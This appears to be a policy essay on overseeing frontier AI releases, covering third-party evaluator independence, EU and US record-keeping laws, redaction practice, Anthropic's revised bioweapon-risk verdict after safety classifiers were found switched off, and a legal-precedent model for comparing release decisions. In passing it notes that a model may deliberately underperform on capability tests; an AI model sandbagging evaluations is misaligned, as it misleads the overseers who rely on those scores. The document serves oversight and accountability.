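METR worked under a third set of terms in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. All three publications carry METR's name, and a reader who skipped the notes at the top could easily give them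 equal weight.

In mid-October Anthropic announced broader access for a six-person METR team. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also said it expects evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and not to hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

Company policies like this can change, and each evaluator has to negotiate separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a common set of minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A small nonprofit can cite this shared minimum when a company offers poor terms, and the company will find it harder to get another evaluator to accept them. Because AEF-1 is only a minimum, a reader still needs to know the terms of the particular review.

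### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An accurate, independent review may still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

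The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

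The 86% includes any flaws that companies fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it may overstate the share of warnings they ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 counted as having no response, the share without any fix would be 43%. Some findings may also have concerned flaws that the developer already knew about. The study is strong evidence of a narrower problem, which is that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

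Developers could solve much of this problem with little effort. When an outside finding is relevant to a decision, the record should state whether the developer accepts it, and either what will change and by when or why nothing will change. The evaluator should then check any change. A flat rejection with reasons is more useful to the next evaluator than silence, because it shows where the two sides disagree.

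### Publishing the evidence or trusting the auditor

Evaluators disagree about how much they should publish. In September 2026, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. The essay is mainly about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that it is too early in that field to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has settled how to measure the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and produce new evidence.

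Cotra sees three benefits in publishing the record. Companies would learn from each other's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately with competitors for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the discussion. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, because they can't tell from a verdict alone whether the investigation was any good or whether the company had picked a friendly evaluator. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but they could decide for themselves what it meant.

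Cotra accepts that evaluators will sometimes have to leave things out. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

Advocates of confidential auditing also worry about companies checking their own work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't produce justified trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have deep, secure access and to publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. Boards and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

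Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. The next requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

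Much of the plan is about keeping auditors honest. They would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and a separate body could withdraw their accreditation. Each audit would also remain valid only as long as the conditions stated in it hold.

The two proposals overlap, and three METR employees are listed as authors on the auditing paper, but they suit different kinds of claim. If a developer says that its model got 86 of 120 questions right, a trusted auditor can confirm it from the logs, and the public loses little by not seeing the questions. But if the developer says that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, the auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Competent people can read the same files and disagree, as METR's own team did. Cotra has the better argument for judgements like that, because a reader who sees only the verdict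 can't tell how much of it depends on contestable choices.

Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard her approach is to follow. The company told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, as Brinsa reports, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Outsiders cannot easily assess this reason, because faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous if automated research is as risky as Anthropic believes, but secrecy also protects the company's business. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

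Showing the hidden evidence to more than one group could reduce that reliance. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggested that Congress should demand the full version. A second team of evaluators could also read the same files and write its conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two teams agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the verdict, and the company would have disclosed nothing more to its competitors.

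### Judging a record from outside

Readers without special access can still check much of a published decision. The steps below use Anthropic's finding on automated research as the example.

1. Find the rule that applied on the day of the decision and split it into its conditions. Here they include the pace of progress and its cause, and evidence for one does not establish the other.
2. Match each condition to the evidence offered for it, and redo any arithmetic that the published figures allow. Check how the developer treated missing data.
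3. See how close the result is to the line. If it is close, look for the range of uncertainty and for a rule, fixed in advance, about which end of the range counts. "Less than two" without a range is a reason to ask for one.
4. Read the terms of any outside review before its conclusions. Note what the reviewers saw, who paid them, whether they could test the model, and whether the company could veto, edit or redact their text.
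5. For each important redaction, ask what it covers, why the company made it, and which conclusions depend on it. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions partly by their scope and by whether it agreed with the stated reasons. If nobody independent has seen the hidden material, treat the point as unsupported.
6. Look for the developer's answer to the reviewers' main criticism, and for a later check that any promised change took place.
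7. Give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence for it. For the February report, METR's were "agree" and "inadequate". Where the deciding evidence is hidden, as it is for the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the verdict should be "cannot tell", with the name of whoever can.

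## Keeping, correcting and publishing the record

Outsiders can check a decision only if the developer wrote it down, kept the record, and marked any errors found later. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice require some of this. Six American companies have also made promises to the White House.

### What the rules require

Companies sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's safety rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories send a Model Report on each of these models to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. The Decoder (2025) reported that the office could enforce the Act's rules from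 August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), closely resembles the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

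*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published the ones below.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
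| **Who** | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| **What they write** | Model Report with test results, reasons for accepting the risk, and an account of how the company decided | Safety framework; report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments; quarterly summary of risks from internal use | As in California | Roadmap for technical safety controls |
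| **When** | By release; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | By release | By release, from 1 January 2027 | By 31 December 2026: internal safety team, external auditor and roadmap. By 31 January 2027: minimum standards for controls, and if possible a board committee review |
| **How long they keep it** | Technical documentation for at least 10 years after release; incident records for at least five | Redacted text for five years | Redacted text for five years | No period among the dated commitments |
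| **Who may see it** | AI Office sees everything; the public may get a summary | Public sees the reports, with redactions; the Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries in confidence | As in California, but the summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Not part of the dated commitments |
| **Maximum penalty** | Under Article 101 of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None |

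Only the EU Code requires anything close to a decision record. In the Model Report, a signatory has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain whether outsiders influenced the decision to go ahead. The signatory also has to supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The Code does not require signatories to record rejected options or dissent.

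The American laws require less. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and their results, but it can comply without explaining most of its choices. The main exception is that it must publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The retention periods leave gaps too. The Code's ten years cover descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards. A separate paragraph requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions", but it sets no retention period and lets them wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the material. By then, the people who made the decisions may have left. In California and New York, the five-year period applies to text that developers cut from public documents, so it does not cover memos they never published. Developers could close these gaps by keeping every decision record for ten years after the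 release of the last model that depends on it.

American penalties are small for companies of this size. BillTrack50 (2025), a service that tracks legislation, gives California's maximum as $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. But New York's attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes any rules in the framework for keeping and correcting records enforceable, so a cautious company might leave them out. METR (2025) has published a template framework with headings for record keeping, public documentation and a changelog.

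The accord brings in auditors but sets no deadline for them to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee's meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The roadmap may be more useful to outsiders. It should explain how each company will stop its models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", so readers can later compare that plan with what the company did.

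### Redacting a record and keeping the full copy

The American laws let developers redact text to protect public safety, cybersecurity, trade secrets and national security, or to comply with other laws. The laws do not mention names, but readers rarely need the names of junior testers or study participants, and a role or a number can replace them.

Trade secrecy is the easiest of these reasons to apply too broadly. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) set itself a stricter test than the American laws do. It removed commercially sensitive text only where it saw too little public benefit to justify publishing it. METR and an internal review team saw the full text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic used much the same test for its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

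Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month has both good and bad examples of how to mark a redaction. In the part on biological weapons, Anthropic used footnotes to show where it had removed text for public safety. It also kept the number of a removed section and gave the reason for the removal beside it, which makes it easier to match the public version to the full one. But in a list of changes to its safeguards, the third item is just "[Redacted]", so a reader cannot tell why Anthropic redacted the change or whether it made the safeguards stronger or weaker.

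In a document published to comply with California or New York law, that mark would normally be too little. The developer has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret. One line is usually enough:

> R7: For public safety, we removed 40 words naming two customers exempt from the filters. An outside reviewer has read the removed words, and this section's conclusion does not depend on them.

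The number lets a reader, a reviewer and a regulator refer to the same passage. Readers can tell from the last sentence whether they can still judge the conclusion themselves. Reviewers can also show where their conclusions depend on confidential evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and they tried to point out wherever such evidence had affected their conclusions.

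Somebody also has to keep the unredacted copy. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the whole Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send its reasons for accepting the risk. In California and New York, the developer keeps the redacted text. If the state asks for it four years later, officials may struggle to tell whether anyone has altered it.

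A cryptographic hash would give regulators an easy way to check that the full version has not changed since the public version was published. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out a long document from its hash. The developer prints the hash of the full version in the public version, and a regulator who later receives the full version recalculates the hash and compares the two. The developer should hash the whole document, because a hash of one redacted name would let people try likely names until one matched. A hash cannot restore a lost file, so the developer also needs a second copy, ideally with an outside custodian.

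### The verdict Anthropic revised

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". One of the main protections for its stronger models was a set of classifiers, programs that check what users and the model write and block dangerous content in real time. Anthropic said it vetted users manually before exempting them from the classifiers. It listed up to 10,000 exemptions at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

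The list was badly incomplete. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, published on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

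The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so finding the dangerous exchanges required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the humans had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for 378 of the other 440, leaving 62.

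These numbers are fairly reassuring given the large volume of traffic. But the red-teaming label does not fully clear a transcript, because Anthropic acknowledged that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker this access.

Anthropic also revised its February verdict. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change "a quiet retroactive downgrade" and reports that the category moved up in severity, in effect from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

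Someone who reads only the February report will still believe that the classifiers covered everyone outside a short list of carefully vetted exemptions, and that the risk was very low. The beliefs about coverage and vetting were already false in February, when the gap was still open, and Anthropic has withdrawn the claim of very low risk. The contractors outnumbered the life sciences company's exemptions by about five to one.

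Even people who followed the news in August could have missed the correction, because the new report was 186 pages long and most coverage led with the misalignment rating, which also rose from very low to low. Anthropic raised that rating in its assessment of a new period, but it revised the weapons verdict because it had been wrong about the earlier period.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. That seems fair, since outsiders would probably never have discovered this flaw.

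Comparing the total number of exchanges with the number the classifiers had screened might have exposed it sooner. The February list included only the exemptions Anthropic knew about, and the difference would probably have been far too large for those to explain. When a decision relies on a safeguard, the record should therefore include how someone checked that the safeguard was running, and on what share of the traffic.

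### Rules for amending a record

California's law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York's will do the same from January. Both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew of the gap in February, so the exemption would probably cover its report. A developer that repeated such a claim after finding the gap would have a much weaker defence. Neither law requires a developer to amend an old report.

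The EU Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The update must include a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to make the update, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. Slow internal approval can therefore delay the correction considerably.

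Anthropic's case suggests that the developer should keep the old version online with a notice at the top, because someone who follows an old link will not see a correction in the next report. The original text should stay below the notice, since readers may need to know what the decision-makers believed at the time.

Version numbers should show whether a change matters. The developer can use a new whole number, such as 2.0 after 1.0, when it changes a conclusion or a fact that supports one, and 1.1 when it fixes a spelling mistake or a broken link. If unsure, it should ask whether anyone who relied on the record would want to know about the change. Under this test, Anthropic's April changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called minor in one place and partly substantive in another, would get a new whole number.

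For a serious error, readers need to know when the error began, when someone found it, when the company fixed the underlying problem, and when it amended the record. Anthropic published its correction at least three and a half months after closing the gap. A company has good reason not to publicize a gap that is still open, and reviewing 133 million exchanges takes time. But once the company has closed the gap, it can mark the old verdict as "under review" the same day and add the findings later.

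If Anthropic had followed these rules, the notice on its February report might have looked like this.

| Entry | Notice on the February 2026 risk report |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0; the text of 1.0 follows this notice |
| Type of change | Correction: the original was wrong when we published it |
| Dates | Error began May 2025; found [date]; gap closed April 2026; record amended 14 August 2026 |
| Old wording | Risk from known chemical and biological weapons: "very low but not negligible" |
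| New wording | Low |
| Reason | The classifiers did not run for about 50,000 people on human feedback platforms |
| Decisions to recheck | Every later release decision that used the old verdict |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. Anthropic's system cards build on its latest risk report, so the cards for models released between February and August, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, relied on a conclusion that the company later withdrew. The classifiers were running on the feedback platforms again by the time it released those two models, and both release decisions may well still be sound, but readers of the cards need to know that somebody has checked whether they are.

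Each record should list the earlier records it relies on, to make that check possible. When the developer corrects a record, it can then search for every decision that cites that record and notify the person responsible for each. That person should reply by a fixed date that the decision stands, that it stands for different reasons, or that they have reopened it. The developer adds the reply to the decision's record. Nobody should use a reopened decision to justify a new one until the person responsible has settled it.

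Notices could multiply quickly if every correction triggered them along a long chain of decisions. The developer can limit them by sending notices only when a corrected record gets a new whole-number version, and only for decisions that cite that record directly. If one of those decisions then gets a new whole-number version, the developer sends notices for the decisions that cite it.

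## Deciding whether an earlier decision settles a new case

When a developer relies on an earlier decision, someone has to decide whether it covers the new model. Judges in common law countries such as England and the United States routinely decide whether an earlier ruling covers a new case. The philosopher John Horty has built a formal model of part of this practice, which also works for test scores.

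### Binding and persuasive decisions

Grant Lamond distinguishes two kinds of authority in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think that the people who made it got it right, for example because they had enough time and evidence. It has practical authority if later decision-makers must follow it simply because someone with the power to decide made it. A precedent with practical authority binds even a judge who thinks it was wrong, while other decisions are at most persuasive.

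Whether a decision is binding depends on who made it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) uses a simplified version of the English civil courts, in which higher courts bind lower ones but not the reverse. The Court of Appeal also binds itself, the Supreme Court can depart from its own decisions, and county courts bind no court. An AI developer could set similar rules. Decisions by a board committee might bind the safety group, whose decisions might bind the test teams, while another company's decisions would only be persuasive.

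Lamond points out that the usual argument for following precedents, that similar cases deserve similar treatment, doesn't justify repeating a mistake. For an AI developer, repeating a mistaken release is usually worse than repeating an overcautious delay, so it makes sense to give clearances less binding force than findings that a model needs more protection.

### The reason for a decision

Only part of a judgment binds later courts. Lawyers call this part the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the disputed point that led to the result. Anything else the judge says is *obiter dicta*, remarks made in passing.

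Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace rare weapons experts because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic also remarked in passing that the model could probably speed up expert teams, but the conclusion did not depend on this. A later team could cite the decision for a model with the same two weaknesses, but not for a model that had overcome them, or as a ruling that speeding up expert teams is acceptable.

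It can also be hard to tell how general a reason is. In a famous case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling might have covered only drinks, or anything made for human use, or any product that can injure people if its maker is careless. Lawyers have to work out which from the court's reasoning. Similarly, if a developer writes that it released a model "because of the filter", it might mean that particular filter, any filter that blocks as much, or any safeguard that stops novices. The people who made the decision can say which they meant in one sentence, so that someone reading the record two years later doesn't have to guess.

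### Distinguishing, overruling and conflict

Lamond illustrates distinguishing with the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property. A court rules that the recipient must return it because they paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let this recipient keep the property by adding an exception to the earlier ruling. The narrower ruling must keep all the original conditions and still give the same result in the original case. Even courts that cannot overrule a precedent can distinguish it.

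This freedom could make precedents useless for restraining a company, because no two models are identical. Frederick Schauer, who sees precedents as rules, argues for a presumption against distinguishing them. Lamond replies that courts don't usually start from such a presumption. He sees a precedent as a judgement about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. They can distinguish it only if the new facts make a better case against the earlier result than the old facts did.

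Suppose a developer held back a model until it had stronger filters, and now wants to release an equally capable successor without them because the successor runs faster. The difference in speed is real but doesn't make the filters less necessary, so the developer would in effect be treating its earlier decision as wrong. Schauer's presumption may not describe courts well, but a company could sensibly adopt it for decisions that require safeguards, because the company has a commercial interest in finding differences between cases.

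Overruling a precedent means declaring that it was wrong. Courts usually require more than disagreement to do this, for example that the earlier decision was plainly wrong. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, in which the majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command" and the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning the principle. Overruling normally changes the law for the past as well as the future. Similarly, a developer that overrules a clearance should recheck the models it has already released based on it.

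Companies can easily overrule an earlier decision without noticing. One team might release a model that scored 70% on a dangerous capability test, and another might later demand stronger safeguards for a similar model that scored 68%. A new model that scores 69% then falls under two contradictory precedents. Di Florio and colleagues formalise the common law's rule of following the more recent decision of the higher court. They also argue that a decision from the same week shouldn't bind, because the second court had no real chance to read it. A developer could use the same rules, and apply the stricter decision until somebody with authority resolves the conflict.

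### Horty's model

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty gives an exact test of whether a new decision is compatible with earlier ones. He argues that courts are best seen as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, rather than as making and changing rules.

In his model, a case consists of the factors that favour each side, the outcome, and the reason for it. The reason is a set of factors on the winning side that the decision-maker considered sufficient. By deciding the case, the decision-maker ranks this reason above all the opposing factors present. A new decision is allowed only if its ranking doesn't contradict an earlier one.

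Suppose a developer is considering a model that gives good laboratory advice and can work for days without supervision. Both factors count against release. In favour, the developer vets every customer and has a monitor that can halt a task. It releases the model and gives vetting alone as the reason. The decision creates this ranking:

{laboratory advice, long unsupervised work} < {vetting}

The next model also gives good laboratory advice, and the developer again vets customers but has no monitor. To hold this model back, the developer would have to decide that the laboratory advice outweighs the vetting. It has already decided that vetting outweighs laboratory advice and long unsupervised work together, so the precedent requires it to release this model.

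If customers could also retrain the model, the developer could either release it or hold it back. It could cite retraining as a reason to hold the model back, because the earlier ranking doesn't cover retraining. But it could not cite laboratory advice alone, because that would contradict the precedent. Horty proves that this test is equivalent to a more traditional one, in which a later court may narrow an earlier ruling only if the narrower ruling still supports the earlier result.

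The reason for a decision therefore determines which later cases it covers as a precedent. If the developer had given both vetting and the monitor as its reason, the precedent would not have covered a model without a monitor. If it had recorded no reason, a later team would have had to assume that every favourable factor was necessary. The release would then have been a precedent only for cases with all the same favourable factors and no new unfavourable ones.

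In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that precedents work better when applied issue by issue than as whole cases. This matters for AI models because they carry several risks. If a new model is less capable than its predecessor at biology but more capable at hacking, the decision to release the predecessor does not settle whether to release the new model. It may still settle whether the biology risk is acceptable, so the developer can concentrate on hacking.

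### Test scores and other graded facts

Unlike vetting, which is either present or absent, a test score is a matter of degree. To compare cases using scores like this, the developer must first state whether a higher value on each measure favours release or refusal. If higher values mean more danger, an earlier release settles a new case when the new model's value is no higher on any measure, and an earlier refusal settles it when the new model's value is no lower on any measure.

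Horty found a problem with simply adding facts that vary by degree to his model of precedent. Any slight difference can become a reason for the opposite result, so a developer could distinguish an AI model at 66% from one at 65% just because 66 is higher. The reason given for the earlier decision then has no effect, and the precedent covers only cases that are at least as strong on every measure.

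One solution is to include a limit in the reason. If the developer released the 65% model because it considered any score up to 70% acceptable with the same filters, the precedent also covers a model at 68%. But the developer has then decided more than the case required, and its record must include evidence for the 70% limit.

### Four new models

This example uses the invented test of 120 laboratory questions from earlier. Model A scored 65%, and the developer released it with filters on biology questions. Model B scored 80%. The developer decided the same filters were not enough and delayed release until it could also vet customers. In both cases, two specialists spent a week on elicitation and the model had no tools. Neither record states a wider limit.

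The developer now wants to release four more models with the biology filters alone. It has tested them with the same questions and elicitation effort.

| New model | Compared with A (65%, released) | Compared with B (80%, held back) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No more dangerous on any measure | Less capable | A settles it: the filters are enough |
| 72% | More capable | Less capable | Neither settles it |
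| 85% | More capable | At least as dangerous on every measure | B settles it: the filters are not enough |
| 60%, with tools | Lower score, but A had no tools | Lower score, but B had no tools | Neither settles it |

The model that scored 72% needs its own decision because Horty's account allows either result. For later cases, only scores between 72% and 80% will remain open if the developer releases the model, or between 65% and 72% if it holds the model back.

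A developer could release models at 72%, 76% and 79% in turn without contradicting any precedent. Only the decision about B prevents it from going further. Without a refusal on record, precedent alone would never rule out the next small increase. Critics of medical device clearance complain of this kind of drift. Every decision that extends the range of released models therefore needs its own full assessment.

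B's precedent sets only a minimum for the model at 85%. It establishes that the filters are not enough, but leaves open whether filters plus vetting would be. Even if the developer later released B with both, that decision would clear a model at 80%, and the new model is above that.

The fourth model has the same score as the first, but its testers ran the test without tools. They should repeat it with tools. If the developer then requires stronger safeguards, it has to cite the tools as its reason, because "60% is too high" would contradict its decision about A.

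These results treat the scores as exact. If A and the first new model had each answered a separate random set of 120 questions, there would be about a one in five chance that the new model, which scored 60%, was really more capable than A. For the developer to be 95% sure that it was weaker, it would have to answer at most 65 questions (54%) correctly. Comparing the models question by question usually allows a smaller margin.

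### Which way a precedent carries

A decision to release a model settles a later case only if the new model is no more dangerous, while a finding that a model needs more protection also applies to more dangerous models. Because new models tend to be more capable than old ones, a developer's past release decisions soon stop covering its new models, but its findings that protection is needed continue to apply.

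High scores are also usually stronger evidence than low ones. A low score may reflect weak elicitation or a model that deliberately performed badly, while a high score is harder to get without the ability. It can still happen, as GPT-6 Astra's memory of known flaws in ExploitBench shows. B's 80% is therefore usually a stronger basis for a precedent than A's 65%.

The rule that findings of danger carry upward has exceptions. Developers sometimes require protection because they can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra High in biology. If B was held back for that reason, better evidence about the 85% model could distinguish its case from B's. The record should state whether the developer found a danger or only failed to rule one out.

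The world may also have changed since the earlier decision. If anyone can now download a model as capable as B, holding back another such model prevents less harm than it once did. This difference is relevant to the new case, though it doesn't make the earlier decision wrong. A later team can see it only if the record gives the date and the baseline.

A less capable model can also be more dangerous. A clumsy AI agent with access to a company's files may accidentally delete more of them than a skilled one would. For accidents, a lower score could count against release, so the developer has to decide for each risk whether a higher or lower score means more danger.

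A decision to clear A may not settle whether to clear the model at 60%. The developer may have accepted A's risk because A was unusually useful, and the model at 60% may offer nothing new. Risks can also add up. If A has a 0.1% chance a year of enabling a serious attack, and the developer releases five more models that each add an independent 0.1%, the total is about 0.6% a year. If attackers would just switch from one model to another, the total might hardly rise. A developer should record whether it accepted a level of risk for one model or for all its models together.

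### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice contains a form of precedent. A signatory can have fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatory must already have shown that the reference model complies with the Code, and the comparison depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks.

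The status affects at least three duties:

- **Outside evaluation.** The signatory doesn't need independent evaluators to test the model. The only other exemption is for a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator.
- **Public summaries.** The signatory doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
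- **Regular reassessment.** The signatory doesn't have to repeat the full risk assessment every six months.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, sets out the exemption from regular reassessment in detail. A developer reassesses its most capable models at least every six months unless one of these conditions holds:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the developer last sent or updated its report to the AI Office. Affordances are the means a model has to act, such as its tools and access.
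2. The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model is similarly safe or safer for each identified systemic risk.

The words "for each" in the last condition prevent a developer from offsetting a greater hacking risk with a smaller biological one. This fits Bench-Capon and Atkinson's argument for comparing cases issue by issue.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a signatory to carry out the full assessment process at least before it puts a model on the market. The signatory doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This exception covers only work on the same model, such as tests of an interim version, so a signatory can't use an assessment of a different model instead.

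Benchmark scores alone would be a poor basis for the comparison, since the 60% model with tools would pass. Under METR's template, the developer would catch this because it runs at least a light evaluation before giving a model new tools. It also runs one after each doubling of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and at the end of each post-training phase. Access for new teams, use in significant internal operations, and new abilities on benchmarks also trigger one. The developer repeats the full assessment after any material change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, or in the assumptions behind its decision to accept the risk.

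"Similar" is also a looser standard than "no higher". Suppose a developer treats scores within three points as similar and compares each model with the one before. Starting from A's 65%, it could release models at 68%, 71%, 74%, 77% and 80% without a full comparison. The last of these has the same score as B, which the developer held back. If the developer had compared every model with A, the last one it had assessed in full, it would have had to reassess at 71%.

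### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Anthropic avoided this problem in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Under that version, it first ran a preliminary assessment of a model. It needed no further testing unless the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of these conditions was enough:

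- automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed an increase equivalent to at least four times the effective compute; or
- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of eliciting ability had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

If two successive models each represented a threefold increase, the second would be a ninefold increase over the last fully assessed model and would need a comprehensive assessment, even though it would not need one if compared only with its immediate predecessor. The six-month condition was also useful, because people can find ways to get more out of a model that hasn't changed.

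This was still not a strict form of precedent, because a model could be almost four times above the last one assessed and need no further tests. That may be harmless if the earlier model failed every dangerous task, but reckless if it nearly passed. A developer that uses such a rule should therefore record how far the earlier model was below the danger threshold and explain why the permitted increase is unlikely to cross it.

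### What breaks the comparison

Developers change their tests often, as OpenAI did with its biology tests for Astra. A score of 60% on a new test can't be compared with 65% on an old one. The developer can run the old model on the new test, but only if it has kept a working copy. It may also have to reconsider the earlier decision in light of the new result.

A test can also become useless without changing. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so no successor can score higher, even if it is much better at hacking. A rule that applies the earlier decision whenever scores are similar would therefore cover a much more capable successor. Developers should exclude from the comparison any test on which the reference model scored close to the maximum.

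Better elicitation is a harder problem. Suppose that a year after A's release, testers have better methods and get 68% from a new model. They apply the same methods to A and get 73%. Although the new model is weaker than A, A's release doesn't cover it, because the people who released A believed that its score was 65%, and nobody has decided that 73% is acceptable with those filters. A's new score is a reason to reopen the decision about A. A year on the market without known harm would be persuasive evidence for both models, but it wouldn't be a binding decision about a model that can score 73%.

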